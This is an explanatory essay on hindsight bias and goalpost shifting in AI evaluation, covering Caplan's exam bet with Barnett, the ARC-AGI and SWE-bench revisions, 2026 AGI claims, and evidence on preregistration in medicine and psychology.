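# Recorded predictions, public bets and capability red lines as checks on goalpost shifting in AI

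## Hindsight, shifting goalposts and the records meant to check them

After an AI system does something new, people often remember having expected it, or decide that it was never much of a test. Four practices guard against this by recording a claim before anyone knows the result, so that readers can later compare the two. Scientists preregister studies, forecasters publish dated probabilities, people who disagree bet against each other in public, and AI developers name capabilities that must trigger a stated response.

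### One exam, graded twice

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm that his labor economics students had taken the previous fall. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that existing AI systems could beat most of their students. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan gave the chatbot 31 points out of 100, using an answer key and a curve he already had, on which 25 points earned a D and 60 an A. In December he had predicted a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans with little comprehension. He acknowledged that his grading was not double-blind. He thought the result mattered because it contradicted Tabarrok's claim and strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the best output.

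In *AI Bet!*, Caplan said he thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would earn A's on five of six of Caplan's midterms by January 2029.

About three months after the first test, a reader of Caplan's blog ran the same questions through GPT-4, a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that OpenAI had just released. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to grade as strictly as Caplan, and gave it 66.

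| Question (points available) | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and labor demand (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on productivity (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing of mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Completion odds and returns (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
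| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The letter grade is more reliable than the exact score. GPT-4 answered differently in the two runs, calling the credit-market statement false in one and true in the other, and the two graders' scores on the minimum wage question differed by 9 points. GPT-4 failed the licensing question in both runs, although it needs only basic supply and demand. Still, the rise from 31 to 73 on the same questions with the same grader is large.

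Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He made that list after seeing the A, so his memory could have distorted it. His earlier posts make it more credible, because any reader can find the D, the 95% and the bet there. He wrote that base rates had failed him, but he did not concede the bet because he still saw a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck.

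He also worried that GPT-4 might have seen his answer key, which he had posted online with the first grading. To test this, he gave it his latest undergraduate exam and scored its answers at 74 out of 90, another A (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). But in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, an economist at the University of Rochester gave it only 4 points out of 90 on questions from his own final exams. Each exam was in effect a small benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, and a record kept on one benchmark is weak evidence about results on another.

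### Remembered probabilities

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning it than one did beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers and separated three levels of the bias: misremembering what one said, believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. These levels only partly overlap, so someone can read their own forecast of 20% and still feel that the outcome was inevitable.

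The distorted memory is the easiest to measure because the original estimate was recorded. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) reports an experiment in which students in three classes at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to a joint space program. Nobody told the students that there would be a second round. After each trip, between two weeks and several months after the first estimates, the experimenters asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire with their original probabilities or, where they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. A last questionnaire asked which of the events they believed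 had happened.

About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they were asked to recall their estimates after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to half to be strong evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the median answers. It implied that students who had given an event a 20% chance, and now believed it had occurred, would remember giving it roughly 61%, though some of the medians rested on five or fewer judgments. Attendance was another weakness, since only 53% of those who made predictions were in class for the second round and the experimenters had to reach the rest by mail.

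Fischhoff and Beyth agreed that it is sometimes reasonable to think an event more likely after it has happened. If an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls, drawing a blue one is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the share of blue. But the students had to recall the number they had written down, and there was only one right answer to that.

By the students' own account, 10% of the outcomes they had given no chance came true, as did 16% of those they had put at 5%. But very few of the events they remembered putting below 30% had occurred, so they remembered few surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth thought this would interfere with learning, because a person who said 30% and remembers 50% will resolve to be ready for the next event that looks 50% likely, and then be surprised again by the next one at 30%.

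### Warnings, reasons and written predictions

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, showed volunteers general-knowledge questions with the correct answers marked and asked what probability they would have given those answers without seeing them. One group first read an explanation of the effect, with a worked example and advice to think of reasons for the wrong answer. That group gave the correct answers an average probability of .631, compared with .622 for a group without the advice and .526 for people who had not seen the answers.

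Those judgments required people to imagine not knowing the answer. Another of Fischhoff's experiments tested whether people could remember the probabilities they had given about an hour earlier. Volunteers who had since learned the correct answers reproduced 53% of their own numbers, compared with 66% for those who had not, and 72% of their errors were in the direction of the correct answer. When asked for Aladdin's nationality, people initially gave "Chinese", the correct answer, an average probability of .134. After learning the answer, they remembered having given it .247.

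Writing a prediction down also does little to help people remember it accurately. Fischhoff and Beyth compared the students who had made predictions with classmates who had not, and who only reconstructed after the trips what they would have said. About two-thirds of these classmates showed hindsight bias for events they believed had happened, compared with three-quarters of the students who had written predictions. The comparison is rough because the experimenters had to use other students' median estimates as the baseline. Giving a reason for each prediction may help more. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, had some participants justify each original answer, and Roese and Vohs cite the study as evidence that this helps recall and reduces the bias.

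Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a moderate mean effect of .39 standard deviations. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier analyzed 122 studies and called the effect small, at a correlation of .17. The two results are close, since .39 standard deviations converts to a correlation of about .19. Guilbault and colleagues also found weaker effects for real-world events than for almanac questions, so laboratory studies that use trivia probably overstate how badly people misremember their views on AI.

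Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about one technique, in which people explain how outcomes that did not occur could have occurred. Physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. The technique works best with no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more take the struggle as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. The habit is useful, but it is a weak safeguard for someone with a reputation at stake, and looking up the recorded prediction is more dependable.

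### Misremembering, denying and dismissing

A written record directly corrects misremembered expectations, provided somebody consults it. Roese and Vohs describe evidence that bystanders to a bad outcome tend to say they knew it was coming, while people who felt in control tend to say they never could have seen it coming. If that carries over to AI, an onlooker and a developer could misremember in opposite ways what they had expected before the same accident, and both would need the record.

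Denying that the event happened is harder to fix. Fischhoff and Beyth found that their students often disagreed with one another, and with reliable press reports, about which outcomes had occurred, even though Nixon's trips were heavily reported. In 8.3% of their answers, the students said that an event had occurred but had received no publicity. An old forecast cannot settle such a dispute unless it came with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true or who won a bet. It also needs an adjudicator, the person, panel or institution that applies those criteria. Some doubts require new evidence instead. Caplan's worry about leaked answers was reasonable, and a new exam mostly resolved it, which no earlier document could have done.

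A person can also admit that an event happened but deny that it matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Barnett quotes, compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that a D was impressive in some sense but that he could not get excited about it. A reader commenting on Caplan's announcement of the bet doubted that exam performance means anything, because school work overlaps so little with the skills people need on the job. A record of what the score was supposed to show helps answer such objections, which scores alone cannot do. Caplan had written that he cared about the exam when the grade was a D, which left him little room to dismiss the A, and to his credit he did not try.

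Goalpost shifting is changing the test for a claim after seeing the result, in order to avoid the conclusion the old test would give. Skeptics do it by demanding more than they originally did, and enthusiasts do it by counting a lesser achievement as the thing they predicted. A dated record of the old test lets readers see either change. The change may still be justified, because the old test may have been a bad one.

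### What each practice fixes in advance

Preregistration means putting hypotheses, measures and analysis rules in a time-stamped record before seeing the results. This fixes in advance what will count for or against a hypothesis. For a test of an AI system, the record would include the questions, the number of attempts and the passing mark. It does not record how likely the researcher thought each result was, and it works as a check only if someone compares the finished paper with the record.

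A recorded forecast is a dated public statement of what will happen by when, preferably with a probability. The probability makes it possible to measure how surprising the outcome was. This measure, called surprisal, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened, so an event forecast at 50% carries one bit and an event at 5% about 4.3. Some forecasts come from individuals and some from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs and the price serves as a rough probability. The wording of a forecast often leaves room for interpretation. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and two forecasters can give the same date for it but expect different things, because people disagree about what the term requires. For some it means matching humans at most intellectual tasks, for others doing most paid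 work, and a few would add physical skills.

The loser of a public bet pays money and suffers some embarrassment, which gives both sides a reason to write the terms carefully and remember them. The bet shows which side each party took, but not how confident they were. Caplan's bet with Barnett would have looked the same whether he thought his chance of winning was 60% or 95%. Neither man had to say what an AI with five A's would imply for the economy.

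A red line is a capability or act that someone has declared in advance must not be reached, or must trigger a stated response. AI developers usually write theirs as if-then commitments, which promise named safeguards or a halt if a model shows a given capability. They publish these commitments in policies called frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks list capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. A forecaster who turns out wrong loses some standing, while a developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to delay a product, so the developer has a stronger motive to reinterpret the line in its own favor. Often the same company wrote the line, runs the test and can amend the framework.

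## When changing the test is fair and when it is goalpost shifting

It is fair to change a test that turns out to be a bad one. For example, a driving examiner who learns that candidates have memorized the route can fairly change it. Someone who changes a test because they dislike who passed it is shifting the goalposts. The two can look alike from outside, but they are easier to tell apart once someone writes out the argument based on the test result.

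### The argument from a passed test

1. Any system that passes test T has capability C.
2. This system passed T.
3. Therefore this system has C.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic who rejects it must reject one of them. Disputes over premise 2 are factual, as with Caplan's worry that GPT-4 had seen his answer key. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as depending on the model, the version of the test, the instructions and software around the model, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date, so the score can change even when the model stays the same.

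Premise 1 usually rests on experience with people. Someone who passes a bar exam can generally also read a contract and notice inconsistencies in a client's story, because these abilities tend to come together in people. They may not come together in a machine. A critic therefore has a good reason to give up premise 1 after finding that a system passed by a method that works on nothing else, but not merely because a machine passed.

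Few people think premise 1 holds without exception, so it is more realistic to treat a pass as evidence of C. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a system with C is to pass than a system without it. If nearly every system with C would pass, but only one in a hundred systems without it would, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of C by almost 100. Someone who rejects premise 1 is then claiming that systems without C pass far more often than people had assumed.

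The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring feature of AI research, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with the line that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two explanations. People may be redefining intelligence to exclude machines, or they may be learning what intelligence is and improving their tests. A long list of abandoned tests fits both explanations, so each revision needs judging separately.

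### Ad hoc rescues in science

Scientists face the same problem when somebody adjusts a theory to fit an observation that contradicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate. Karl Popper thought that Marxist history and Freudian psychoanalysis were unscientific because their defenders could adjust them afterwards to explain anything. He called a conjecture ad hoc if people introduce it to explain a particular difficulty and cannot test it independently. For example, some chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Saying "That isn't real intelligence" is a similar move if the speaker can't name anything else that follows from it.

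Imre Lakatos was more tolerant. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they adjust when the data disagree. He allowed these adjustments as long as each new version predicted some unexpected fact. For a skeptic about AI, the core might be that language models do not understand anything, and the belt might include the claim that nobody can pass an economics exam without understanding. Lakatos would let the skeptic replace the claim about exams if the replacement predicts something new about what the models will fail to do. An enthusiast whose core claim is that AGI is near would have to meet the same condition.

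An ad hoc claim can be true. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to reconcile existing physics with an anomalous result, and physicists detected it decades later. Still, Popper's and Lakatos's criteria suggest what to ask of someone who revises a test.

### Three checks on a revision

**Could the reviser have given the same reason without knowing the result?** Mistakes in an answer key are a reason to correct it no matter who takes the exam. But the objection that a task can't need intelligence because a machine did it can be made only after a machine has done it.

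The main objection to this check is that often nobody suspects a test has a shortcut until a system finds it. An objection raised only afterwards may still be good if other people can verify it separately, for instance by giving the system a version of the task without the shortcut. The check is also easy to cheat, because critics could have made almost any objection earlier, and hindsight bias helps them believe that they would have. A text from before the result that contains the objection is much better evidence.

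**Does the reviser name a new test that could also go against them?** This is close to what Lakatos asked for. But a critic can know that a test is broken without knowing how to build a better one, and should not have to keep quiet about it. The critic should then be less sure whether the system has the capability, rather than conclude that it doesn't. Naming a test is also easy. A skeptic can name a harder one every year and drop it every time a system passes, so readers need to look at the whole series.

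If the person revising a test would have accepted a failure on the old one as evidence against a capability, they must also accept a pass as evidence for it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has the capability and a 10% chance that it will pass the test. If a failure would lower the 20% to 15%, a pass must raise it to 65%, because the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances, must equal the present one. So a critic who was confident that the system would fail, and would have treated a failure as even modest evidence against the capability, should change their mind a lot if it passes.

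Failing a test can be strong evidence even when passing it is weak evidence. A person who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but swimming one length is little evidence that they can. Someone may fairly treat failure as decisive and success as a small step if they said so beforehand. They may also learn something from how the system passed, and this separate evidence can offset part of the change in their view that the pass produced.

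### Hofstadter and chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be a general intelligence and not just a chess player. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter had already changed his mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game in a match it lost. He told the *New York Times* that month that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it did not.

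Someone could have given his reason in 1979, when it was already conceivable that a fast enough search through possible moves would replace thought. Deep Blue made the idea hard to deny. It won even though everyone could see that it had no general intelligence, so winning at chess did not require general intelligence. That result refuted premise 1, and no blind reviser could have known that it would.

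In the same book, Hofstadter also predicted that programs would not write beautiful music until they had emotions as complex as ours. When software by the composer David Cope produced convincing imitations of Chopin in the 1990s, Hofstadter wrote openly about how much this disturbed him. His revision was fair because he admitted that he had been wrong about chess and did not pretend that it had never mattered to him.

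Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports his argument that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" to keep humans distinct. That may be true of many people who lost interest in chess after 1997, but his own case shows that people can also redraw it for a good reason.

### Retiring a coding benchmark

SWE-bench gives a model real problem reports from software projects and uses automatic tests to decide whether its fixes work. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a version with 500 problems screened by software developers. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026),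 the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI could have given both reasons without knowing any model's score. Anyone with the code can read a test and see whether it rejects a correct answer. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so the audit did not simply excuse a bad result or discredit a good one. Its weakness is that the auditors examined the problems that models often failed, so they would not have found tests that are too lenient.

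OpenAI continued to use tests on which its models could score low. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the results that OpenAI reported for its September model, GPT-6 Astra, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. SWE-bench Verified had also carried some risk for developers, who had long advertised gains on it and would have had to explain a fall. Its retirement looks fair, although a developer with competing models is not the ideal auditor.

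In 1919, physicists used a solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. One of the three sets of results disagreed with the prediction, and they discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends this as legitimate because they could test for the damage separately from Einstein's theory. Robert Hudson has replied that there was reason to doubt the damage explanation.

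Even when replacing a test is fair, old and new scores can't be compared unless someone runs both tests on the same systems. Costa made this comparison for two versions of the time horizon, a measure published by the organization METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. Only seven systems had scores on both versions. He found that the new scores were not just the old ones shifted by a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale. He estimated that detecting a 10% departure from a fixed shift would require 23 to 31 shared systems, far more than most revisions have.

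### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet proposed the first ARC benchmark in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI needed a precise measure of intelligence, and that tests that rely on human judges, such as Turing's imitation game, do not provide one. He also separated skill at a task from intelligence, which he tied to how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples.

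OpenAI's o3 model scored well on François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denied that o3 was AGI and proposed a new test in which systems must pursue varied goals in many different worlds. Chollet also declined to call o3 AGI, because of the distinction between skill and intelligence that he had already drawn in his 2019 paper. Some critics objected that o3 relied on brute force. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* answers that evolution also used brute force to shape the human brain, so this objection needs more support before it can disqualify a machine.

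ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every environment. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% at launch and Astra scored 62.7% in September under the standard conditions, so the new test could prove its designers wrong within six months. ARC Prize itself reported that it had been wrong on one point. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game, but Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

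The foundation had also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The test is therefore lopsided, but acceptably so, because the foundation announced this in advance. ARC Prize now calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", which treats the pass as evidence but not as decisive.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a 2007 survey, says a good test should not need to change as technology changes. The ARC tests are not designed to meet this standard, and a critic could fairly ask when the series will end. Chollet offered a stopping rule in December 2024, when he said AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Most people cannot improve an AI system. If a future ARC test requires abilities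 that most people lack, its designers will have dropped Chollet's rule, and they should say so before they test models on it.

### Declaring that AGI has arrived

Enthusiasts can change a test by making it easier. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Four days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, an opinion piece, notes that Huang had already said AGI had arrived in March, when he was asked about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company.

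OpenAI has an old test on record in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The results it published for Astra include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores do not settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition, since nobody has said what scores would. But to claim AGI under its own definition, OpenAI would have to argue that Astra meets it. Brockman instead called the term a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet. He was candid about the vagueness, but it means that no result could have counted against his claim, which therefore does badly on all three checks.

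Someone can say that AGI is here without having lowered the bar. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks that AGI came with the first large language models because they could do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig published that view in 2023, so he was not adjusting it to fit Astra. He thinks other people have raised the bar by confusing generality with superhuman ability. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. The two disagree about what “AGI” means, so a test result cannot resolve their dispute.

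### One model, two scores

Astra received two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it keeps between steps. The standard harness is the same for all developers' models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7% with it. The other harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness, and 96.7% even with its reasoning setting switched off.

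OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

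The higher number is reasonable in that people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, and any developer who uses OpenAI's model can switch on the same features. These reasons for testing the model this way would hold whatever it scored. But the 99.9% describes the model together with its memory software, and comparing it with a score obtained without that software makes the test easier for one side only. The Next Web also reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%. That matches Astra's score at its highest reasoning setting, while the 99.9% came from a lower one, which suggests that OpenAI switched to the best of several runs.

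ARC Prize wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the standard harness. It published this statement with the scores, so it is weaker evidence against goalpost shifting than if it had been published in March. If someone had forecast in March that some model would pass 90% by the end of the year, without naming a harness, the forecast would now be right or wrong depending on which harness is used.

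### Whether an advance prediction counts for more

All three checks favor people who committed themselves early. Philosophers disagree about whether those people deserve the advantage. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its value, and that predictions look better because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it.

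Explanations built from the data can be well supported. Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score, which comes entirely from the data and is as secure as a claim can be. So a skeptic who explains a model's success afterwards may be right, and so may an enthusiast who explains a failure.

Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment for the other side. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is about 1.6 in 10³⁰, so the second person very probably has a method that works.

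The same reasoning applies to commentators on AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a commentator has a perfectly reliable method and a 90% chance that the commentator is tossing a coin. After five correct yes-or-no predictions, the chance that the commentator has the reliable method rises to about 78%. Five explanations given after the event leave that chance at 10% if the commentator would have found an explanation whatever happened.

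Marc Lange showed how the difference can disappear. If the 99 flips alternate perfectly between heads and tails, people trust both predictions about the next flip equally, because they can see the pattern for themselves. John Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* and argues that the time order never matters in itself, only whether a result follows from the core of a theory or was used to adjust it. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober make a similar argument about overfitting, which happens when a theory follows the accidents in its data too closely. They argue that a successful prediction is a useful sign that the author did not overfit, but that readers who can inspect the theory and measure how complicated it is gain nothing from knowing when the author saw the data.

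Most of these philosophers could accept that advance prediction is at least a symptom of something good. That is enough for public argument about AI, because readers rarely see how a commentator reached a view or how many other explanations they tried first. For the same reason, it matters that predictions are dated honestly. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, reports the view that a scientist who presents an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction is doing something similar to fabricating results. People with hindsight bias can misrepresent their explanations in this way without realizing it.

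The danger grows with the number of explanations available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but some were likely to appear by chance among so many comparisons. A researcher who had predicted one of those correlations beforehand would have had much better evidence for it than one who picked it out of the results.

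## Preregistration and what it has achieved in science

Medical trials can go wrong in the same way as the study of infant experiences, because they usually measure several outcomes. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures twelve independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure but does not remove the problem. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from picking out a lucky outcome afterwards, and medicine and psychology have tried it on a large scale.

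### What a plan contains

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, required six things of a preregistered plan before they would compare it with the published article. In a study of whether an AI tutor improves exam marks, the six might look like this:

- a hypothesis: students who use the tutor will get higher marks
- a list of variables: use of the tutor, and the exam mark
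- a way to measure each one: login records, and marks from teachers who don't know who had the tutor
- a sample size: 200 students
- a procedure: a random half of the students get the tutor for eight weeks
- a statistical model: a named test that compares the two groups' average marks

A good plan also states whose data the researchers will exclude, since dropping a few awkward participants can change a result.

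The researchers then upload the plan to a repository run by someone else, such as the Open Science Framework or, for medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov. The repository dates the plan and locks it. ClinicalTrials.gov does allow amendments, but it keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can look up what an entry contained when the trial began. The time stamp shows that the plan existed by a certain date, but the researchers may already have seen results by then.

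In ordinary preregistration, nobody has to review the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish after seeing the findings. With a registered report, the researchers send the journal their plan, reviewers criticize it, and the journal accepts the study before anyone has collected data. The journal then publishes the results whether or not they support the hypothesis, so the researchers don't need an exciting result to get published.

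### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure a trial names as its main test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

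Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to make one of those the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported a success, almost exactly the earlier rate. This is consistent with researchers before 2000 having chosen their outcomes late, although no record could prove it.

The comparison is badly confounded because registration arrived alongside other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparison drugs as an explanation, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

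Their tables show that about half of the early trials judged success by an indirect measure such as weight, blood pressure or the state of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This difference does not explain the drop, which is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Of those, 7 of 14 early trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. The tables also weaken the case that registration caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Their researchers must have registered them partway through, so the registry entries do not show what they intended at the start.

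### Registered reports in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think the gap plausibly arises because registered reports reduce false positives, the selective publication of successes, or both.

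It is hard to believe that psychologists guess right 96% of the time. But researchers choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt or for repeating other people's experiments, which could explain some of the gap. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with early criticism from reviewers and a promise of publication, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

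Ordinary preregistration, in which no editor has committed to the plan, seems to be a much weaker restraint. Researchers paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found almost the same average share of positive results, at 69% and 68% respectively. (Both figures are far below 96% partly because this comparison counted many results per paper rather than only the first hypothesis.) The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Here too, the researchers running each study chose whether to preregister, and careful people may have been more likely to do so.

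### Switched outcomes and rejected letters

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those specified before the trial began, without disclosing the change. To see how common it was, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They searched each article for the outcomes listed in the trial's protocol or registry entry from before it began. They counted disclosed changes as correct because the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which all five journals were listed as endorsing, allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

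Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes in 58 of 67 trials (87%). The average article left out almost half of the planned secondary outcomes and added about five new ones without declaring them. Serious cases were less common, though 13 trials (19%) failed to report a primary outcome at all. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the switches changed any trial's conclusion. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that checked, switching favored statistically significant results in half the trials.

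The team then wrote to the journals with a correction for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
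| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, though the comparison had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* editors said inaccurate registry entries were the responsibility of the people who oversee the registries. Editors at *Annals* wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship" and wrongly accused the project of treating every change as bad science.

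The editors' concern about the quality of the records was reasonable. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. But that conflict is a reason for the article to explain which set it used.

These replies help explain why registration became nearly universal while switching remained common. Many major journals required registration, so researchers who skipped it risked rejection, but those who registered one outcome and reported another usually faced no penalty. The registry made the switch detectable, but someone had to spend hours comparing the registration with the paper, and a journal then had to print a correction or refuse the paper. Registered reports build some of this checking into the journal's review, because the journal already has the approved plan when the finished paper arrives.

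### Badges for plans that nobody checked

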